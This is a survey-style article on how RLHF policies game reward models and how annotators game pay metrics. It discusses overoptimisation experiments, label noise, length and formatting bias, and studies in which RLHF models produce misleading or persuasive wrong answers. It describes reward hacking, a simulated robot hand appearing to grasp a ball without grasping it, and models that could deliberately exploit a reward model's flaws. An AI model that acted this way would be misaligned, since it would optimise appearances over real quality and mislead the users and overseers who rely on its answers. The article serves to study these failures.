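# Gaming of Reward Models and Annotator Pay in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

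## How human labels become a reward, and how annotators are paid

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company pays annotators to compare pairs of answers and trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. It then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF because much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as writing a letter of condolence, has no automatic test comparable to checking whether a program runs.

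The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. The metric a company uses to evaluate an annotator's work is also a proxy. Gaming a proxy means raising it without improving what it stands for. A policy can raise its reward score without answering better, and an annotator can raise the company's metric without judging more carefully.

### From one comparison to a trained policy

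Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a blood thinner. The starting model writes two answers. One is three sentences long and advises the user not to combine the drugs without a doctor's approval, because doing so raises the risk of serious bleeding. The other has five friendly, well-organized paragraphs and first mentions the bleeding risk in the fourth. An annotator reads both and picks the short one.

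Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write such a preference pair as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is the label, which is 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. They treat Z as a random draw from a population of judges, with no single right value. If 90% of that population would prefer the short answer, the true preference probability p is 0.9, and one careful annotator in ten will honestly choose the long one.

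The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r(x, y). The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The left side is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ given the prompt, and exp is the exponential function. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, one point gives 73%, and 2.2 points give the 90% in the warfarin example.

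Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible under this formula. They do this by minimising −log P(chosen ≻ rejected | x), averaged over all the pairs. A single comparison has very little effect, but any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers across many pairs will raise or lower the score. This happens whether or not annotators chose for that reason, because the data don't record their reasons.

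Then the policy's own training begins. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy writes to them. π₀ is the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

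The penalty is needed because the annotators compared answers of the kind that π₀ or a similar model writes, so the reward model has little data on other kinds. In the objective's exact solution, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the penalty gives less protection when β is small. If the reward model overrates an answer by e points, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored rival are multiplied by exp(e/β). An error of half a point multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by about 148 when β is 0.1. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they shift the odds in the same direction. A policy optimised far enough against the score can reach overoptimisation, the point past which true quality falls while the score still rises.

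Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. It uses the same labels, so any flaws in them still affect the policy.

### Labels with and without attention

Everything so far assumes that the annotator read both answers. Liu and colleagues replace that assumption with a simple model of effort. With probability η, the attention rate, the annotator judges the item with care and the label follows the true preference probability p. Otherwise the label is a coin flip. The chance that the label favours y₁ is then

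P(Z = 1) = η · p + (1 − η)/2

For the warfarin pair with η at 0.8, this comes to 0.82, compared with 0.90 under full attention. A reward model that fits those labels will put the two answers about 1.5 points apart instead of 2.2. Coin flips pull every pair towards a tie but do not change which answer gets most of the labels, so a company can offset much of this kind of carelessness by buying more labels.

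The model does not require annotators to act in bad faith. Liu and colleagues say that exhaustion and lack of expertise commonly cause poor labels, and that without monitoring people will tend to choose answers that save effort. They also cite several studies that report noise above 20% in preference datasets. If every pair had an obvious winner, a 20% error rate would mean an η of about 0.6. But many pairs have no obvious winner, so some of that noise is honest disagreement, and the labels alone do not show how much.

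The basic model gives each annotator one η for all items, easy or hard, and treats every lapse as random. It cannot represent a tired annotator who habitually picks the longer answer. That is a serious omission for the study of gaming because, unlike random lapses, such a habit leaves a pattern that a reward model can learn.

### Who does the work and what it pays

AI developers buy much of this labour through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Besides choosing the better of two answers, contractors now write prompts, critique drafts, caption video and grade finished work against checklists. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. The same article reports pay of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and up to $150 for poets. A video editor in Houston,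 who now captions clips and rates generated videos, answered an advertisement offering up to $45 an hour.

Those are the better-paid jobs. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026), a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn for training AI, Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour. The average for AI trainers overall is $31, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. The article also mentions workers on LinkedIn who report earning about 3 euros an hour, though their own statements are the only evidence for that figure.

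Advertised rates vary by platform as well as by skill. *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the rates advertised each day on the job board AITraining.jobs. On 4 December 2026, its medians for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Part of that gap may reflect different jobs, since the category combines several professions, and the figures are advertised rates rather than records of what annotators were paid.

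An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when work is irregular. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star. That is roughly $133 each, or little more than an hour of paid work a day at the company's stated average of $111 an hour.

Pay takes a few basic forms:

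- Under hourly pay the annotator earns by time worked, often with tracking software running on their computer.
- A piece rate pays for each completed item, whatever its quality.
- A bonus adds money for a good quality score, either as a fixed sum for passing a test or in proportion to the score.
- Loss of access to work is the penalty that can stand behind any of these: a contractor whose score falls too low finds no more tasks on offer.

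Actual contracts mix hourly and piece-rate pay. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a communications specialist on a project where the client cut the time allowed for each task. She could lose her pay for any task that ran over. Her contract was nominally hourly, but the limit gave her the same incentive to hurry as a piece rate, because one extra minute can cost a worker the whole payment. Colleagues on the same project worried that a single badly rated task would end their contracts.

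Four quality scores are common:

- Gold questions are items with known answers, which the company hides among the ordinary ones.
- Agreement is the share of items on which the annotator's label matches that of an expert or of other annotators.
- Reviewer ratings are marks that a second, usually more senior, worker gives to finished tasks.
- Time taken serves as a warning light, on the theory that a very quick judgement cannot have been a careful one.

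All of these are older than RLHF, and companies used them for jobs where each item has a correct label, such as marking whether a photograph contains a bicycle. Liu and colleagues point out that preference pairs usually have no correct label. An annotator who disagrees with the expert may be careless or may have different taste.

### Goodhart's law on both sides

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a pattern in the statistics is likely to break down when somebody starts using it to control the outcome. This is often paraphrased as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. In their model, a regulator cannot see the goal, G, and so keeps whatever scores above some cut-off on a metric, M.

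The regressional variant requires only noise. If M is G plus random error, the items with the highest M will tend to have both a high G and a positive error. If a developer has the policy write a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is probably good and probably overrated. The same happens when a company ranks annotators by their scores on gold questions. If a hundred annotators, all with a true accuracy of 80%, each answer twenty such questions, about seven will score 19 or 20 by luck.

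*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the discount to apply to a high score. But the discount depends on how the errors are distributed, which has to be known. If the errors are bell-shaped, a higher score still means a better answer on average, though the improvement is smaller than it appears. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the discrepancy between goal and measure has long tails, increasing the measure further can become useless for the goal, which the paper calls weak Goodhart, or harmful to it, which it calls strong Goodhart.

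Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score leads to cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose annotators usually preferred answers with a caveat to answers without one. A policy heavily optimized against the resulting reward model may then write answers that are mostly caveats, even though annotators never compared answers of that kind.

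A company that keeps only the annotators with the highest agreement may be keeping the ones who copy. If 70% of people prefer the same answer on each pair, two careful annotators working independently will agree on 58% of pairs, and someone who always guesses the popular answer will match a careful annotator on 70%. Agreement of 95% on such pairs cannot come from careful, independent work, and suggests that the labels have a common source.

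In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure and a goal move together until somebody acts on the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. A company makes the same mistake if it sets a minimum time per item because careful annotators take longer. Recorded times go up, but annotators may not spend the extra time reading.

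Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them. In their notation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Paying annotators for a quality score closely fits that description, because the annotator still wants to save effort and now also wants a high score. Having a chatbot do the judging can achieve both. A spokeswoman said in the article Mint carried that Mercor has caught some contractors doing this.

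The matching case for a policy would be a model that works out what the reward model overrates and deliberately exploits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this case out on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. That judgement applied to the models of 2022, and the paper warns that its measured laws might break down for stronger ones.

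*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post replying to an earlier version of the fourfold scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional Goodhart hardly seems to be what the original law was about. It also objects, more tentatively, that the adversarial category is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. Defining a category by agents is useful for RLHF because it marks a difference between the two optimisers, the training algorithm and the annotator. The algorithm finds overrated answers by trial, and the policy doesn't have to represent the reward model's flaws. An annotator knows that a test exists, can compare notes with colleagues, and can change tactics the same week the test changes.

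The second proxy, the annotator's quality score, also affects the first, the reward model's score. The annotator chooses an attention rate η to maximise pay minus effort, and pay depends on the quality score, which tracks η imperfectly. Labels made at that η become the data for r, and the policy maximises r minus the KL penalty. A company that changes its pay formula therefore also indirectly changes what its reward model scores highly.

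Developers pool the labels of many annotators and often mix in AI-generated data before training, and Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to judge one annotator reliably from the finished model's performance. The company therefore has to base pay on a more direct measure of the annotator's work, taken before anyone knows how the labels will affect the policy.

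## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

A reward model can improve a policy's answers under light optimisation but make them worse under heavy optimisation. An example with only three possible answers shows how.

### How a rare bad answer takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) constructs an example in which a model, before training, responds to a prompt with a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Users would find these acceptable with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to true acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as length or flattery, and the bad answer has far more of that feature than the other two. As a result, the bad answer gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the middling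 one.

This reward model is good at scoring the answers the starting model normally writes. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability, and it correctly ranks two different answers drawn from the starting model 92% of the time. But it scores the bad answer 0.02 higher than the good one.

In the exact solution of the training objective, the outcome depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty:

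| β | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | KL from start | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

When β is 0.1, training mostly moves probability from the middling answer to the good one, as the developer wants. When β is 0.04, the policy rarely gives the middling answer, and acceptability is close to its peak. As β falls further, the policy can raise its reward only by moving probability from the good answer to the bad one, which the reward model scores 0.02 higher. Training multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the good one by exp(0.02/β), which is 1.2 when β is 0.1 and 55 when β is 0.005. As β approaches zero, the probability of the bad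 answer approaches 1 and acceptability approaches 0.4.

A developer who watched only the average reward would see steady progress down the table. Testing the reward model on fresh pairs from the starting model would not help much, because only about 4% of those pairs would contain the bad answer. The bad answer was also rare in the original labels, so they did little to correct its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as the general pattern: high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that were scarce in the reward model's training data.

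Gans built the example to fail, so it cannot show how soon a real policy reaches the turning point.

### The experiment that measured the decline

Measuring how true quality changes as a policy is optimised would take a great many human labels, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They defined true quality as the score given by a reference reward model with 6 billion parameters. The reference labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the reference.

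The reference model is larger than every proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tests a defence in the same design, explains that this size difference imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes none of the policy's parameters, but the answers that survive still differ from the ones the policy usually writes, and a formula gives the distance:

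KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for KL can be derived by giving each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. An answer of rank u is n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be chosen from n draws as to appear in a single draw. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the chosen answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, assuming that no two answers tie. Choosing from 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4 nats, the unit when the logarithms are natural. Choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9, and from 60,000 about 10.

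Plotted against d, the square root of KL, the reference score followed two simple curves:

- For best-of-n, R(d) = d · (a − b · d).
- For reinforcement learning, R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

R is the gain in true score over the starting policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. In both formulas, a sets the initial rise in R and b sets the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

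Differentiating the formulas shows that the true score for best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL to reach its peak, so a developer can infer little about one method from a KL that is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted true score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

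Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to variants of Goodhart's law. If the proxy score differed from true quality only by independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising by a fixed fraction of each rise in the proxy score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. Because true quality fell instead, they attribute the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves away from the kinds of answers the proxy learned from.

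Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed roughly constant as the reward model grew while *b* shrank smoothly, so a larger reward model delayed the decline more than it steepened the early rise. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought almost no improvement, while training on 8,000 different comparisons brought a clear one.

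A policy with 6 billion parameters performed better before optimisation than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from it, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the true score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in true score but cannot raise that peak.

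### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

The constants in these curves had no clear relationship to the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of log M and K.

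Their theory treats answering as a selection problem. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks among relevant answers without regard to reward, and the trained policy picks after seeing the labels. Its average gain then satisfies

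gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two halves, with separate proofs.

**The KL budget.** If the rewards of the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve, the probability of an answer at least z standard deviations above average is very roughly exp(−z²/2). A policy that gives only such answers must have a KL divergence of about z²/2 nats from the starting policy. With a KL budget of K nats, the average reward can therefore rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The formal proof uses an inequality from information theory, which gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

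The number of labels limits how far the policy can improve on the average answer. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about the other answers, so the best estimate for each is the average. However large its KL budget, the policy cannot do better on average than the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve, which has an expected value at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

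With 1,000 relevant comparisons, for example, the labels cap the gain at 3.9 standard deviations, and any KL beyond 7.6 nats adds no further gain. With 10,000 comparisons, the cap rises only to 4.5. This slow growth matters when a company decides whether to pay for more labels or for better ones.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which yields a full ranking. For large budgets, this gets within a factor of √2 of the limit. If the label noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, they rank answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. The errors average out as the number of answers grows, although the guarantee is weaker for small datasets.

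The bound explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proof that a policy can approach the limit uses an ideal reward model, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the labels. It therefore scores every unlabelled answer as average. Optimising against that model can stop helping but cannot do harm on average. Real reward models extrapolate and sometimes give very high scores to answers unlike any that annotators have compared.

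To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each, and split each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs. This gave 300,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies on between 600 and all of them. They measured gains on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, first with best-of-n and then by reweighting the answers according to the exact solution of the training objective. For each value of M, they recorded the highest true score reached at any amount of optimisation.

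For the 0.6-billion proxy under best-of-n, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the larger proxies, the line in √log M explained 98.9% and about 97%. The evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is strong. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant, although √log M fitted better for the larger proxies.

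The experiment increased the number of comparisons only by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each prompt. Its results therefore don't show whether a company should collect more pairs on the prompts it already has or find new ones.

For the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The √log M line still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation. Plain log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy, but the difference was again not significant. The researchers suggest that noisy labels need larger datasets before the pattern becomes clear. It is encouraging that the law still holds with a third of the labels flipped, but these flips were independent and mostly affected pairs with similar scores, and errors from a habit that many annotators share would not average out in the same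 way.

The budget K should therefore grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody has directly measured p, which is how well labels on some prompts carry over to others, so the rule gives a rate of increase but no starting value. Ten times as many labels justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, so in best-of-n a developer can increase n roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

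This advice is less well tested than the law itself. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also selected among answers a fixed model had already written, and they leave policy training to future work. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so a figure of 2.3 nats may not apply to it.

### Training without a separate reward model

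In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same decline with direct preference optimisation, even though it skips the reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged how often the resulting summaries beat human-written ones.

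Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. In the runs with the loosest constraints, they peaked after a quarter of the training data, so developers can train past the peak before the model has seen every training pair once. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well. The smallest model's win rate fell soonest. The largest model, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

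Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that preference pairs don't determine how much probability a policy gives to answers outside the data. Suppose the data contain two labels, one ranking answer A above answer B and the other ranking B above A, and nothing about a third answer, C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the training loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives A and B 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and C the remaining 98%. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that were absent from the data.

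They also checked whether accuracy on preference pairs predicts the quality of the resulting policy, and found no discernible relationship for models of a given size. That fits the three-answer example, where a reward that ranks 92% of pairs correctly still produces a bad policy under strong optimisation.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

A natural remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's new answers and train the reward model again. In the three-answer example, the share of drawn pairs that compare the bad answer with the good one rises from about 2% before training to 43% after strong optimisation, so annotators' labels would soon correct the bad answer's score.

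Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final true score rises by b · d · log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Even then, each round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied labels for 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from the start had negative true scores. By the fourth round, every method of carrying labels forward kept scores positive at those distances, if each round restarted from the original policy. Gains levelled off after about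 three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every setup.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because the fourth reward model then learned from four times as many labels as the first. But policies also improved considerably when the reward model used only the latest batch, so fresh labels help even when the total number of labels doesn't grow.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average true scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the answers after prolonged training. A new reward model can penalise a recurring flaw, but if the policy rarely produces answers without it, the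 training algorithm has few better answers to reinforce. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement, but did not correct the runs that had overoptimised most severely.

### A model in place of people

All of these experiments use a model to judge true quality. Three use a larger reward model, and the study of direct preference optimisation uses GPT-4. This makes it affordable to measure precise curves. The experiments show that optimising against an imperfect copy of a judge can lower the score the judge itself gives, but they do not show where the decline would begin if people were the judges.

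A riddle in the appendix of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows how the reference reward model can differ from human judgement. The riddle is about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small proxy reward model is used to choose from 10 answers, the top choice is "A sponge", which has a reference score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 answers, the top choice is a description of a tornado, which scores −0.34. With 30,000, it is a sentence about potholes, which scores 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as better than the sponge, though most people who asked the riddle would disagree. The fitted curves average over many questions, which smooths out erratic individual scores but does not remove the reference model's consistent mistakes.

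The proxies may share some of those mistakes, since they learn from the reference's labels and, in this experiment, have the same architecture. A shared mistake counts as true quality in the experiments, so with human judges the decline could come earlier than it does in the curves. The policies were small too, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

The labels in these experiments are also unusually clean. Even the noisy ones in the study by Aouad and colleagues come from a judge whose underlying scores never change. Human annotators get tired and take shortcuts, and they can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They describe this mismatch between labels and what people want as a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiment does not measure.

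## How annotators' shortcuts become errors that the policy exploits

Suppose 70% of people who read two answers carefully would prefer the shorter one, and annotators read carefully 70% of the time, so η is 0.7. The preference the reward model learns depends on how annotators choose the other 30% of the time. If they flip a coin, the shorter answer wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 64%, of the labels. If they pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the shorter one wins only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

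Under the Bradley-Terry model, careful labels would put the shorter answer 0.85 points ahead. Coin flips cut its lead to 0.58, and the habit of choosing the longer answer puts it 0.04 behind. Under strong optimisation, even a gap that small can decide which answer the policy gives, as a gap of 0.02 did in the three-answer example.

Collecting more labels corrects for random guesses. With 100 labels on pairs like this one, the shorter answer wins a majority more than 99% of the time. But if annotators habitually pick the longer answer, more labels make the wrong result more certain. With 10,000 labels, the longer answer wins a majority about 98% of the time.

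The habit reverses the preference in a pair whenever η · p falls below one half, so it reverses close calls first. In a pair like the warfarin one, where p is 0.9, annotators would have to neglect 44% of items before the preference reversed. If people prefer the shorter answer by only 55% to 45%, neglecting 10% is enough.

### Why an error rate can hide a habit

A company that tracks only the average error rate may not notice the difference. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer in half of all pairs and the longer one in the other half, always by 70% to 30%. The length habit spoils labels in the first half and improves them in the second, and the two effects cancel out in the average:

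| | Careless labels are coin flips | Careless labels favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matching the majority view, shorter answer better | 64% | 49% |
| Labels matching the majority view, longer answer better | 64% | 79% |
| Average | 64% | 64% |
| Fitted reward for being the better answer | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Fitted reward for being the longer answer | 0 | 0.68 |

The last two rows come from a reward model that gives one amount of reward for being the answer most people prefer and another for being longer. When annotators have the length habit, a policy gains slightly more reward by lengthening an answer than by improving it, and lengthening is usually easier.

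### What random noise does to trained models

Most experiments on label noise have studied random errors. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects noise rates from earlier work, counting a label as noisy if it disagrees with a trusted source such as a domain expert. The rate was 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations; about 22% for AI judges on summaries of Reddit posts; and 35% to 37% for reward models on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. These figures don't show how much of the noise follows a pattern.

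To measure the effect of labelling errors, the three Google researchers labelled pairs of answers with an 11-billion-parameter reference reward model, then corrupted the labels by known amounts. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels using direct preference optimisation, and measured how often the reference model scored the policy's answers above those of the starting model. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%.

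The policy still beat its starting model at 45% label noise. An annotator who reads one item in ten and guesses the rest would have that error rate if every pair had a clear winner. At 50% noise, where labels carry no information, training made the policy slightly worse. A stronger KL penalty did not generally help.

The experiment used three kinds of noise: flips at a fixed rate, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the score of each answer. At equal rates all three did similar harm, and Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise, not its type. But none of the three favours a feature that a reward model could learn, such as length, so their conclusion covers only unsystematic noise. They left out a systematic shortcut from an earlier robotics benchmark, a simulated judge who looks only at the last part of each candidate, because they considered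 it unrealistic for text.

### Length and formatting

A formula for weak optimisation shows how a bias in the reward reaches the policy. The exact solution of the training objective weights each answer by exp(r/β), which is close to 1 + r/β when r/β is small. The average of any feature f then changes by about

Cov(f, r) / β

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers to the same prompt. If the longer ones tend to score higher, the policy's answers get longer, whether or not length caused the higher scores.

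*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the policy they optimised against it wrote long answers of lower quality.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, planted the bias themselves and followed it from label to policy. They began with policies that had trained for 600 steps against a small reward model. These policies' answers averaged about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. Deleting all of this formatting while keeping every other character lowered the reward by almost half a standard deviation.

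They then retrained the reward model nine times on the same 5,997 pairs, changing only the labels. For each of four features, about 600 pairs consisted of an answer and a copy without that feature. In eight versions, they shifted the labels on these pairs for or against the features. The ninth, a placebo, kept the old scores. For headers and bold text, the shift was large enough to change a 50% label to 98%.

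The retrained models carried the bias over to new prompts. Compared with the placebo, headers and bold text became worth 0.61 to 0.83 standard deviations more when the labels favoured them, and 0.69 to 0.79 less when the labels disfavoured them.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning from six starting policies against all nine reward models, for 54 runs. Before the first run, they used the covariance formula to forecast how each feature would change. In the six versions they analysed, the forecasts had a consistent direction in 20 of 24 cases, and all 20 were right. The forecasts also explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. However, the researchers had to fit the constant, because early in training the response did not depend on β as the exact solution implies.

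In the other two versions, the labels favoured closing summaries and disfavoured headers. None of the planted labels targeted length, yet answers kept growing until 48% of them in one version and 30% in the other reached the length limit. A company that finds a habit in its labels therefore can't assume that the policy will exaggerate only that habit.

The experiment shows that a strong, consistent bias in about a tenth of the pairs is enough to change a policy. Because the researchers planted the bias, the experiment can't measure how often annotators have such habits.

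### Confident tone and persuasive wrong answers

Length is easy to count, but a confident tone is harder to separate from quality because people who know a subject often sound sure of themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, whom Wen and colleagues cite, found that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF. The share of answers that the evaluator rated perfect rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, the frequency of vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and that of empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims rose by 4.2%, and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 4.1%. Ratings and misleading language rose together, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone, and weasel words often sound unsure rather than confident.

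Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

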